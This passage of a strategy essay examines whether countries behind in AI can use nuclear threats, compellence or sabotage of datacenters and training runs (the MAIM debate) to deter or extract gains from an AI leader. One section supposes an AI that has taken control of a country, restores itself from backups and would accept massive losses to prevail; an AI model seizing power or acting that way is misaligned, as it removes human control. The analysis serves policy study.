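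By 1974, China had deployed about 25 DF-3 missiles, which were mobile but took four hours to prepare for launch. American intelligence now credited China with "a modest but credible nuclear retaliatory capability against the USSR". China's own leaders didn't share this confidence until the mid-1980s, because they knew how few of their missile regiments could launch without outside help. Wu concludes that adversaries begin to believe in retaliation once a state has missiles that can reach them, move around and hide.

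Twenty-five slow missiles were enough in the 1970s because nobody could be sure of finding them all with the satellites and analysts of the time. This is good evidence that a few dozen imperfect weapons can change what a superpower believes. But an AI leader might find such missiles much more easily. It might also have better spies inside the laggard's forces, and so learn that the crews weren't ready.

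North Korea shows how much deterrence a poor country can get from a similar number of warheads. It probably has about 50 today. The American economy is roughly a thousand times larger than North Korea's, yet the US has not attacked North Korea since its first nuclear test in 2006. The US and Israel have attacked the nuclear facilities of Iran, which has no nuclear weapons.

The comparison probably overstates what the warheads achieve, because North Korea also has artillery within range of Seoul and a defence treaty with China. In 1994, when North Korea had at most a bomb or two, the Clinton administration considered bombing its main reactor but held back. The US would also gain little by conquering the country. North Korea's weapons have helped to keep its government in power, even where they have failed to win concessions. But North Korea has never faced an adversary that was confident of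 destroying those weapons.

### Would an automated power fear retaliation less?

In all these cases, governments depended on their people to build weapons, pay taxes and serve in the army, so a state that lost its cities lost much of its power. An AI leader with automated industry could keep most of its power even if it lost cities. If its factories could double in number every year by building more factories, it could replace a loss of half of them in one year and a loss of 90% in a little over three.

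An AI that had taken control of the country might fear retaliation even less. It could run in many places at once and restore any destroyed copy from a backup. If it cared only about the long run, it might accept the destruction of 99% of its own side, as long as the remaining 1% could rebuild and no opponent was left.

Human leaders value their people for more than their labour. They have family and friends in the cities, they would have to govern the survivors, and most wouldn't want to spend years in a bunker. Even if robots did all the work in New York, a democratic government would probably still want near-certainty before it risked the city. This restraint could weaken over time, since rulers who no longer depend on citizens for taxes or soldiers have less reason to listen to them. It is weakest where citizens already can't remove their rulers.

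Automated industry also has weak points. Copies of an AI are useless without computers to run on, and datacenters, power stations and advanced chip factories are far fewer than backups and harder to hide. A laggard could target these instead of cities. Fifteen warheads on the right factories might stop the yearly doubling until the leader rebuilt them. The leader could disperse and bury its factories in advance, but that would cost money and slow its growth.

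If an AI that doesn't care about people is in control, threatening cities won't deter it. The laggard would have to threaten the computers, power plants and factories the AI needs for its own goals. A country with 300 weapons might do enough damage to deter it, but a country with 20 weapons, of which one hits on average, could destroy only one site out of hundreds.

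## Can nuclear threats win a share of the gains from AI?

A nuclear arsenal that prevents an invasion may still not win its owner any of the gains from AI, because making the leader pay a promised share (compellence) is harder than keeping it from attacking (deterrence). Schelling's *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), explains why the two tasks differ.

### Why compelling is harder

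A state that wants to deter an enemy can lay a minefield and wait, indefinitely if deterrence works, leaving the enemy to decide whether to set it off. A state that wants to compel an enemy has to act first, and be able to stop once the enemy complies. Schelling illustrates the difference with two cars. A driver who parks across the road leaves the other driver to decide whether to crash. To make the parked car move, the other driver has to drive so fast that only the parked driver can still prevent a collision.

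Nuclear weapons are much better suited to deterring a state than to compelling it to act. If a deterrent threat works, nobody has to carry it out, so the threatened punishment can far exceed the value of what it protects. A compellent threat often becomes believable only once the punishment starts, and the punisher must be able to bear it until the other side gives in. A state can keep up a blockade for months, but not a nuclear war. Schelling recalls a film in which a pirate holds a knife to a captive's throat to learn where some money is hidden. The captive says nothing, because both of them know that a dead man can't reveal the hiding place. Similarly, an AI leader devastated by a nuclear attack couldn't share its gains with a laggard.

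A nuclear threat meant to make the leader share its AI profits needs a deadline, while a threat meant to deter an invasion does not. The deadline has to give the leader enough time to comply, but not so much that it can ignore the demand. The laggard also has to specify how much it wants, which companies' profits the money should come from, and whose accounts will be used to measure those profits. A leader that decides not to invade can say it never meant to, but if it starts paying after a nuclear threat, other laggards will see that it gave in.

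The leader must also believe that paying will end the laggard's demands. A laggard that obtained 5% of the leader's AI income by threatening war could ask for 10% the next year. For demands that take time to fulfil, such as "payment of tribute over an extended period", Schelling proposes a pledge, a hostage or a threat that can be repeated. A laggard can provoke repeated crises, but it probably could not fight a second nuclear war.

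In *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, Ruiz and Preble (2026) accuse advocates of larger arsenals of treating weapons meant to prevent a catastrophe as tools for extracting concessions. A laggard with a good deterrent could make the same mistake.

### Why the statistics disagree

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), in *Standoffs*, examined 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded a change from another and threatened force. They counted a threat as successful if the target met every demand and the challenger didn't have to use force. Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20% of the time and other challengers 32%. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, its success rate was 16%.

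After adjusting for conventional power, stakes and past conflicts, Sechser and Fuhrmann found no statistically significant difference between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers in how often their threats succeeded. They argue that nuclear weapons can't seize territory or free hostages, that using them would bring a huge international backlash, and that the state making a demand rarely has its survival at stake. The US couldn't make Iran release the embassy hostages in 1979, although Iran had no nuclear weapons and would have lost little by complying. Harder demands don't seem to explain the nuclear states' results, since only 51% of their demands concerned territory or leadership, against 72% for other states.

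By contrast, Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, found in data on 20 crises between nuclear powers that the state with more nuclear weapons was more likely to win. Kroenig argues that superiority reduces the damage a state would suffer in a nuclear war, which lets it run a greater risk of one.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each side counts. Kroenig's data record who came out ahead in a crisis, whether or not anyone made a demand. About 85% of the crises in the database he drew from contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, American aircraft carried Belgian troops to rescue hostages in the Congo, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. Kroenig's data list this as an American victory over the Soviet Union, although neither country had demanded anything of the other.

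In *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III* (2013), Sechser and Fuhrmann add that Kroenig got 52 observations from 20 crises partly by entering each pair of opponents twice, once as a win and once as a loss. Kroenig also compared arsenals without counting those of allies. In the Berlin crisis of 1961, the Soviet Union had more nuclear weapons than Britain or France, but fewer than the US, which was bound to defend both. Kroenig's method counts the Soviet success against Britain and France as evidence that nuclear superiority helps states win crises. When Sechser and Fuhrmann included allied weapons, the advantage of superiority disappeared.

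Kroenig objected in the same online debate that their own data implausibly make military weakness look like an advantage. They replied that weak states often have good reasons to resist, and that in both datasets a state's behaviour during the crisis predicted the outcome better than its conventional strength did. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) suggests that such studies conflict because nuclear crises follow different logics, so the results depend on which cases a researcher includes.

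Few of the cases in either study involved a nuclear threat. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser 2024) found nuclear threats behind only six of the 50 demands by nuclear states in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, and in 17% of Kroenig's cases. Downes and Glaser searched for every demand since 1945 that a state had backed with an open or implied nuclear threat, and found ten. Three plausibly worked: the American demands that Japan surrender in 1945 and that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba in 1962, and the Soviet demand that China return to border talks in 1969. With only ten cases, a 30% success rate is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

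In all three successes, the state making the threat had far more nuclear weapons than its target. The Soviet Union tried and failed to push the US, Britain and France out of West Berlin in 1958 and 1961. This record is discouraging for a laggard, but the weaker side sometimes gets something. In 1962, for example, the US secretly agreed to remove its missiles from Turkey.

Other research is more favourable to laggards. Higgins, in *Survivability Not Superiority*, reanalysed Kroenig's data and linked victory to an assured second strike, which a fairly small arsenal can provide. Downes and Glaser also cite Fanlo and Sukin, who argue that weak states make more credible nuclear threats because the weak states with little at stake give way before a crisis begins.

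Downes and Glaser think that when states can foresee a nuclear threat, the less determined ones on both sides back down early, so those that remain are about equally committed. Relative arsenals then matter less than what each side learns about the other during the crisis. They matter more when the threat comes as a surprise, as it did to Japan. An AI leader would hardly be surprised if Russia or China threatened it over a broken promise. It would have considered that possibility before it stopped paying, and if it stopped anyway, it probably expected to withstand the threat.

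### "Share the gains or we launch"

Suppose a laggard's position is worth 100 if it receives its share, 60 if the leader excludes it, and zero after a nuclear war. Launching after being excluded wouldn't recover the lost 40 and would destroy the remaining 60. Even if exclusion left the laggard with only 10, launching would leave it worse off. In practice, an excluded country might be no poorer than it is today, though much poorer than the leader.

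The threat to launch is therefore believable only if exclusion would be at least as bad for the laggard's rulers as a nuclear war, or if the leading power thinks they are vengeful enough to fire anyway or have given up the choice. Exclusion might be that bad if the rulers expected it to bring down the government and lead to their deaths. A laggard could in principle give up the choice by building a system that fired automatically after a missed payment, but then a banking error or a disputed invoice might start a nuclear war.

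Goldstein and Salib describe a threat that missile defences couldn't stop. A weak state could hide a stockpile of nuclear weapons in a remote place and threaten to detonate it all at once, which might cause a nuclear winter. They have in mind a state facing destruction. If a laggard instead used the threat to demand income, it would be even harder to believe than a threat of an ordinary launch, because the laggard's own people would starve too.

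### Threatening a risk

A government that would never choose nuclear war might still take steps that make one more likely. Schelling called this a threat that "leaves something to chance", and strategists call it brinkmanship. A laggard could put its forces on alert or move missiles forward, raising the risk that an accident or misunderstanding starts a war, and offer to stop once the leader gives it a share of the gains from AI.

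With the values above, a laggard would accept up to a 40% risk of war to get its share, because a 60% chance of 100 is worth the same as a certain 60. If the leader's position is worth 100 when it keeps everything, 90 when it shares and zero after a war, it would accept up to a 10% risk of war to avoid sharing. If both sides know these limits, the leader should give in first. The next table shows how the limits change with the circumstances.

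| Situation | Most risk the laggard would accept | Most risk the leader would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion leaves the laggard at 60 | 40% | 10% |
| Exclusion leaves the laggard at 95 | 5% | 10% |
| Exclusion leaves the laggard at 5 | 95% | 10% |
| Exclusion leaves the laggard at 60, but the leader would still have 80 after a war | 40% | 50% |

The last row applies Kroenig's mechanism to an AI lead. Missile defences and dispersed factories could let the leader outlast the laggard in a crisis, even if the defences couldn't stop every warhead. The second row implies that laggards have less leverage if they would do fairly well without a share. They have less to gain from a crisis, so the leader can expect them to back down.

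Real governments are much more cautious than these figures imply. Sechser and Fuhrmann found that nuclear-armed challengers made shows of force in 78% of cases and non-nuclear challengers in 74%, so there is little sign that having nuclear weapons makes leaders bolder. They think leaders dislike giving up control over whether a war starts. Kroenig answers that deterrence theorists have worked on the problem of making nuclear threats credible since 1960 and have identified several ways around it, including brinkmanship.

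The target also has to understand the signal. In October 1969, President Nixon put American nuclear forces on alert for more than two weeks, hoping that the Soviet Union would press North Vietnam to negotiate. Nuclear-armed bombers circled over the polar ice. But Nixon wanted to hide the alert from the American public, so it was too limited to look serious, and nothing tied it clearly to a demand about Vietnam. Downes and Glaser report that the Soviets were unsure of its purpose.

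Using nuclear threats to collect a yearly payment would be especially dangerous. If a laggard needed a crisis with a 2% risk of war every year, the chance of at least one war over 20 years would be about 33%. A laggard would do better to demand something it could keep, such as computers on its own soil.

### Calling it deterrence

A laggard might try to avoid these difficulties by announcing that exclusion from AI threatens its survival and that it will treat exclusion like an invasion. Its demand, "don't exclude us," would then sound like deterrence.

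Calling a demand for a share of the gains from AI "deterrence" doesn't change what the laggard would lose by launching or who has to act first. Schelling points out that making an opponent stop something it is already doing is much like compellence, because the threatener again needs a deadline and may have to move first. He also argues that a state can't truly commit itself with words alone. In September 1962, the Soviet Union declared that an attack on Cuba would be the beginning of "the unleashing of war". When the US Navy surrounded the island six weeks later, the Soviet Union called this piracy and avoided calling it war.

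The recasting is more plausible if the laggard is already receiving its share, because stopping the payments would then be a visible change by the leader. It is more plausible still if the laggard's hospitals, power grid and food supply depend on the leader's AI, because a sudden cut-off could kill people much as a blockade would. But that dependence would also give the leader a powerful threat of its own.

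Exclusion might also threaten the laggard's survival indirectly, if the leader used its growing wealth to build weapons that could disarm the laggard. The laggard could then more believably demand that the leader not put sensors near the laggard's submarine bases or build thousands of interceptors, because these demands directly concern its survival and the leader can meet them by doing nothing. Nuclear threats are therefore probably better at limiting the leader's weapons than at securing money.

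### North Korea's bargaining for aid

North Korea is the closest historical case of a poor state using a nuclear programme to get income from a far richer adversary. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium production at Yongbyon. In return, the US promised 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year and an international project to build two power reactors. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US provided about $1.3 billion in aid between 1995 and 2008. More than half was food, much of it sent in response to famine, so North Korea earned less than $1.3 billion from nuclear bargaining.

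North Korea was paid mainly for not making plutonium, and it could resume production if the payments stopped. In late 2002 the US accused it of secretly enriching uranium, and the oil shipments ended. North Korea then expelled the inspectors and restarted its reactor. It could carry out this threat and survive, and later offer to suspend production again for another payment, as it did in 2007.

North Korea did not get more aid as it built more weapons. It was promised the most before its first nuclear test in 2006. A 2012 deal for 240,000 tonnes of food collapsed within weeks over a planned rocket launch. By 2019 North Korea had tested missiles that could probably reach the US, but President Trump still refused Kim Jong Un's request to lift the main sanctions in exchange for closing the Yongbyon nuclear complex. Broken agreements had made the US more suspicious by then, which may explain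 the refusal better than any weakness in the arsenal. North Korea openly made nuclear threats in 2013, 2016 and 2017, but Downes and Glaser classify them as deterrence.

A laggard could copy the method by offering to limit its warheads, admit inspectors or keep people in charge of its launch system. A leader might pay well for that while it still feared the weapons, but it would pay less as its defences improved. The $2 trillion share in the earlier example is also about 1,500 times the total the US gave North Korea in those 14 years.

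Nuclear-armed allies of the leader might win a larger share of the gains than its enemies. Downes and Glaser discuss a theory that acquiring nuclear weapons brings concessions even without a threat. Three of the four cases offered as evidence involve concessions from allies. In the fourth, the US recognised communist China, but it also wanted China's help in isolating the Soviet Union.

### Small steps below the threshold

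Goldstein and Salib argue that nuclear deterrence protects a country's territory but not its influence abroad. America's arsenal already failed to stop Russia from invading Ukraine, which did not threaten American survival. They expect an AI leader to win wars of this kind much more easily, and perhaps to start more of them. A laggard with an intact arsenal could then lose its allies, its foreign markets and its say in world affairs without being invaded.

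The leader could also break its promise gradually. Schelling calls this "salami tactics" and gives the example of a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet submerged, then stands up, then wades. An AI leader could pay a month late, then change how it calculates profits, then replace some of the cash with credit for an older model. If it cut the payment by 5% every quarter, the payment would be 56% smaller after four years. No single cut would justify a nuclear war, and the leader could attribute each one to an accounting error.

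The reply is that the leader doesn't know where the threshold for escalation lies. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a nuclear power might escalate over issues that include the survival of its regime. A long decline in income might eventually threaten that survival. If each of those 16 quarterly cuts had a 1% chance of provoking a nuclear war, the total risk would be about 15%.

Even a much smaller risk should deter a leader that weighs costs against gains. A 5% cut in a $2 trillion payment saves $100 billion. If a nuclear war would cost the leader $200 trillion, the cut is worthwhile only if its chance of causing the war is below 1 in 2,000. The leader might well believe the chance is that low. Each cut that passed without a reaction would make it more confident, as would an AI that predicted the laggard's decisions well.

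Schelling observes that uncertainty can also help the defender, because a state that sometimes reacts when it doesn't have to makes every small trespass riskier. The Soviet Union gradually increased its military presence in Cuba for a long time before it went too far in 1962. But a laggard that can react only with nuclear alerts would have to risk war over violations as small as a late payment to build that kind of reputation.

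A laggard would do better with a punishment proportionate to the offence. In June 1945, French troops occupied a valley in northern Italy that France wanted to annex, and said they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until the troops left. The French withdrew without a fight. A laggard that makes something the leader needs could similarly delay shipments when the leader pays late.

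## Can a country that is behind threaten to sabotage the leader's AI projects?

A laggard that can't credibly threaten nuclear war over its share of the gains might instead threaten to sabotage the leader's AI projects. Wrecking a datacenter or a training run (the long computation that produces a new model) would kill few people, so the leader may find the threat easier to believe. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, based a theory of deterrence on such threats, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

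### What MAIM proposes

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state with sole control of a superintelligence could dominate all the others, and would endanger them if it lost that control. Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project whether they expect it to succeed or to go wrong. On this view, they will respond with sabotage if a state races to build superintelligence alone.

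Rivals would escalate in steps, first spying, then covertly disrupting training, then launching open cyberattacks, then striking datacenters or their power supply, and finally attacking targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest step gives the leader several chances to back down.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang offer this partly as advice and partly as a description of the AI powers' current situation. The evidence for the description is thin. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks why nobody yet sees threats or sabotage against AI projects, apart from export controls. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, notes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most reports describe Chinese experts as expecting a gradual competition with no approaching moment of defeat.

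Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025). They say that military cyber units routinely prepare to disrupt rivals' technology, and that norms will change as governments grasp the stakes. Nuclear deterrence, for example, would have sounded absurd in 1930. Norms may well change, but preparations can't deter the leader if it doesn't know about them.

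### Striking first instead of striking back

Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a country threatens to stop a rival's AI project before it is finished, whereas under nuclear deterrence it threatens to punish an attack that has already begun. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The laggard doesn't need a second-strike capability, because it would be the one to attack first.

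MIRI classes most of this as deterrence by denial, which means convincing an adversary that its attempt will fail, rather than deterrence by punishment, which means convincing it that it will regret succeeding. Denial is usually less likely to escalate, but it has to be almost certain to work.

The laggard also has to act on its spies' forecast of what an AI project will become, whereas a government that retaliates for a nuclear attack is responding to explosions on its territory. Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, which worked because neither side could gain by striking first. Under MAIM, both sides would stand permanently ready to strike first.

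The leader can deter sabotage by threatening nuclear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar American warnings as proof that a vaguely worded threat can deter. If they are right, the same warnings should deter the cyberattacks that MAIM relies on.

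### Where is the red line, and who can see it?

Nothing in AI development is as unmistakable as a missile launch. Wildeford and Delaney expect the leader to advance in small steps, none of which would justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they have named a red line, an "intelligence recursion" in which AI systems design the next generation of AI with full autonomy. They add that red lines needn't be exact. In their example, the US has never specified how much damage from a cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid with one. Delaney later gave another example in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Russia is more careful because it doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its jets.

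This reply refutes the claim that deterrence needs a precise line, but it doesn't justify the particular line proposed. If AI did 90% of a laboratory's research almost instantly and people did the remaining 10% at their old pace, research would go ten times faster without being fully autonomous. At 99%, it would go a hundred times faster. A leader could therefore get most of the benefit of a recursion while keeping a few people involved and denying that it had started one.

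Drawing the line earlier causes other problems. MIRI notes that a model built to be good at programming will usually also be better at AI research, so an earlier line would forbid ordinary commercial products. Developers often can't predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can make a finished model more capable by giving it better tools.

A laggard must also be able to tell when the leader crosses the line that would trigger sabotage. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that this is harder than MAIM's supporters admit. Suppose the leader has ten large AI projects and one is a recursion. The laggard's spies have a 90% chance of recognising the recursion and a 10% chance of wrongly flagging each of the other nine projects. On average, they will flag 0.9 recursions and 0.9 harmless projects, so half of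 their alarms will be false.

Hendrycks and Khoja's best answer is that security at most AI laboratories is so lax that a well-resourced state can find out what is going on inside, though this holds only until the laboratories improve their security. They also say that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is true, but it doesn't help a laggard decide when to act.

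Finally, they expect the threat of sabotage to win inspections, which would improve visibility. MIRI calls this circular, because a laggard can't threaten to punish forbidden projects until it can tell which projects are forbidden. A laggard with a few good sources could partly avoid this problem by starting with a modest demand and learning more from each concession, but it would be making its first threats when it knew least.

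### Is there enough time?

MIRI also warns that a recursion might be over before a rival could detect it and respond. Suppose a laggard needs a month to notice a recursion, a month to convince its government to act and a month to mount an attack. It would have nine months to spare if the recursion took a year, but if the recursion took six weeks, the leader would have superintelligence before the laggard's government had decided what to do.

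Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have a recursion taking months to years, and that if it is faster, inspections would let states enforce earlier red lines. The timeline is only a forecast, and a laggard that wrongly relied on it would get no second chance. The argument for inspections is stronger. Abecassis wants the red line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in datacenters, because outsiders can monitor both. However, the earlier the line is, the more of AI's benefits the leader has to give up, and the harder it will resist.

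Mazarr argues, conversely, that if superintelligence arrives in many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others, the laggard will have plenty of time but never a moment when it clearly should attack. MAIM therefore works best at an intermediate speed. Delaney thinks it is plausible that the transition will happen at such a speed, taking months to years.

### Would sabotage work?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would be as reliable as a nuclear strike, because the leader could rebuild datacenters, move training elsewhere or spread it over many sites. MIRI notes that developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises Abecassis has watched, the US and China slowed each other's AI projects with espionage, cyberattacks and even physical strikes, but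 never stopped them.

If the laggard carried out one successful attack every six months, and each destroyed two months of progress, a two-year project would take three years. To stop the project altogether, the laggard would have to destroy progress as fast as the leader made it.

Hendrycks and Khoja accuse Wildeford and Delaney of judging MAIM by the standards of retaliation. They also point out that today's AI projects are vulnerable because they depend on hardware worth billions of dollars, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily, and on supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. This is a convincing case that sabotage can do serious damage, but it doesn't address the objection that the leader would repair the damage and carry on.

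Wildeford and Delaney worry that AI could disguise one country's attack as another's, leaving the victim unsure whom to punish. Hendrycks and Khoja's reply to this is better. They argue that the risk of sabotage can deter a leader from starting a project even if it never learns who was responsible. But a laggard that wants concessions can't stay anonymous, because the leader has to know whose demand it is refusing. The leader might also blame the wrong country and attack it.

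### If being sabotaged costs no more than stopping

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr made a more basic objection in an earlier RAND essay. A leader loses its project whether it gives in to the threat or defies it and suffers sabotage, so it may as well go ahead.

Let *V* be what the leader would gain by finishing, *q* the chance that sabotage stops it, and *L* whatever a failed attempt costs beyond the loss of the project. The threat deters the leader only if

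*q > V / (V + L)*

| Extra cost of a failed attempt (*L*) | How likely sabotage must be to succeed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Even certainty leaves the leader no worse off for trying |
| 5% of the prize | More than 95% |
| 25% of the prize | More than 80% |
| As much as the prize | More than 50% |

The extra loss includes wasted investment and any damage to the power grid or other industries. If superintelligence brings lasting global dominance, these losses are small by comparison. The belief that would lead a laggard to sabotage the project therefore also makes the leader very hard to deter. A laggard can raise *L* by threatening wider attacks, but those threats have the same credibility problems that make nuclear compellence difficult.

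Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. A leader that expected sabotage would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down. If it ignored repeated warnings, other states would at least know what it intended. All this may be true, but Hendrycks and Khoja are conceding that the threat might not deter the leader. They also say, without giving evidence, that no state would pursue dominance at all costs if it expected such a robust response.

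The proposal to threaten only the most dangerous methods is stronger. If the leader can avoid sabotage by developing AI more slowly, it gives up only the advantage of going faster. Suppose finishing quickly is worth 100 to the leader, finishing slowly is worth 80, and a failed attempt leaves it 5 worse off than not trying. Sabotage would need a 95% chance of success to make the leader give up AI completely, but only about a 19% chance to make it choose the slower method. That is much easier, but it requires the laggard to leave the slower project alone.

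Taking China as the saboteur, Delaney estimated a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance that its attacks will then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the US will then back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that the whole sequence happens. The first two estimates give a 42% chance that attacks cause a six-month delay, whether or not the US then backs down.

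### Iran's strikes on Amazon's datacenters

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services datacenters in the United Arab Emirates, which rent computing to other organisations. A nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. According to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, this was the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure. American and Israeli forces had just killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Iran was also striking military bases, airports, hotels and oil facilities across the region.

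An Iranian news agency said Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site to learn how it supported enemy military activities. Amazon said only that a nearby strike had caused the damage in Bahrain. RUSI considers it highly likely that Iran aimed at the datacenters in the UAE, but highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the US or Israel used them for military work.

Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centers in the Gulf and cut their power, and the fire-suppression systems then caused water damage. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports that the strikes disrupted about 60 AWS services. Banks, payment systems and delivery apps had outages.

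AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are separate sites with their own power and cooling, so that customers can keep working if one fails. The strikes disabled two of the UAE's three zones at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that standard recovery plans failed because they assume a local fire or power cut.

Recovery was slow. At the end of April, Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported that 37 services were still disrupted. On 15 September, more than six months after the strikes, AWS announced that it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of the UAE zones. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. The delay reflects more than a single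 morning's attack, since Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* reports that Iran hit the sites several times. Repair crews also worked under an uneasy truce.

After the first strikes, another Iranian news agency published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. AWS urged its customers to move their work to other regions. By September the UAE was considering underground datacenters, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Amazon had committed $220 billion to infrastructure in 2026.

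The strikes are strong evidence that datacenters are physically vulnerable. Fences and guards don't stop drones, and an attacker doesn't need to hit the servers. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Winter-Levy as saying that knocking out some of the cooling units can take a whole site offline. Backup sites close to each other also offer little protection against an enemy that can attack them all at once.

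The strikes are much weaker evidence about whether a laggard could deter an AI project. Iran was already at war, so it didn't have to decide whether stopping a project was worth starting a war. It had not told the US to halt any AI development, and the damaged sites mainly ran ordinary commercial services. The sites were also just across the Gulf, in two small countries without nuclear weapons. A laggard that wanted to stop an American training run would probably have to hit the United States itself. American companies kept releasing stronger models throughout 2026, though Iran hadn't tried to prevent that.

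### Why the threat expires

Sabotage is more likely to work before a model is fully trained, when destroying the right datacenter and the saved copies of the partly trained model may be enough to destroy the project. Once training is finished, the leader can keep copies in dozens of places, and the laggard would have to find them all. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. AWS customers in the Gulf lost data stored only in a single damaged zone but kept data that had a copy elsewhere.

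Copies of an AI model still need computers to run on, so a laggard that could no longer erase the leader's AI could still limit its use by attacking datacenters. But the number of targets grows as the leader builds more datacenters and learns to train models across several sites. Mazarr says neither the US nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

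The leader can also bury its datacenters or surround them with air defences. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that protecting a project against every kind of sabotage would take so much time and effort that the leader would become less competitive. That is a good argument when the race is close, because a leader three months ahead would risk losing its lead if it spent a year on construction. A leader three years ahead could take that year and stay in front, so sabotage protects a laggard less the further ahead the leader is.

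AI can strengthen the leader's defences by repairing flaws in its software and watching its networks for intruders. The RAND critics observe that a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked could then prevent them from attacking. The laggard's threat is therefore strongest before the leader reaches superintelligence, so the laggard has a reason to act early.

MAIM's supporters accept that it is temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja want it to hold for some years, until states can verify each other's compliance with an agreement. A supporter who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's essay wrote that states should meanwhile keep their AI projects vulnerable, for example by agreeing to concentrate their computing power. Delaney lists measures that would help, such as building datacenters in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and forgoing the strongest level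 of cybersecurity.

The leader has good reason to refuse to keep its security weak, because that would also expose its models to criminals, terrorists and every other government. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat heavy hardening, combined with a refusal to negotiate, as confirmation of belligerent intentions. Since March 2026, however, a leader can cite the threat of drones as its reason for burying a datacenter.

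Researchers at RAND recommend that the US protect its AI industry from attack, which is the opposite of what MAIM requires. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the industry resilient enough to withstand attacks. Mazarr would disperse, conceal and harden it, and have the US and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI. This would make a war over AI less likely if both countries stayed roughly level. But if one pulled far ahead, the other would have given up the threat of sabotage, which it could have used to enforce the leader's promises, and received only another promise in return.

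### Delay, or a share of the gains?

Sabotage is in some ways a better threat than nuclear weapons for making a leader share its AI income. A laggard can do a little damage, stop when the leader pays and start again if the next payment is late. Suppose the leader has promised 5% of its AI income. Shutting down all its AI for 18 days a year would cost it about as much as paying, and the loss would grow with that income. But a laggard that can reach only a tenth of the leader's computers would have to keep them offline for half the year to cause the same loss. Each attack would also shrink the income that the laggard hopes to share, and the leader could sabotage the laggard in return.

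Timing is a bigger problem. The laggard can do the most damage while the leader is still developing superintelligence, but most of the gains will come later, when the leader's AI is widely copied and well defended. A leader that promised to start sharing them in ten years might no longer fear sabotage by then. The laggard would do better to trade its threat for something immediate, such as chips, access to current models or a slowdown.

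A slowdown helps a country most if it is close behind. If a laggard trails by three months and sets the leader back by six, it takes the lead, unless the leader sabotages the laggard's projects too. In the successful outcome Delaney describes, the US and China negotiate a long joint slowdown and share the future. China would then benefit from developing its own AI and would not depend on American payments. A country with no advanced AI industry would gain little from the same delay except more time to bargain.

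A laggard could get part of the gains by stealing a model, without relying on the leader to promise a share. The supporter of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's essay counted such theft as sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Wildeford and Delaney thought China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, but Delaney warned that China might have too little computing power to compete even if it had the same model.

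## Do chips, lithography, minerals and energy give their suppliers bargaining power?

A stolen model still needs chips to run on, and no country makes advanced chips alone. A laggard that supplies part of the process can threaten to stop selling, which doesn't require attacking anyone.

### How trade turns into leverage

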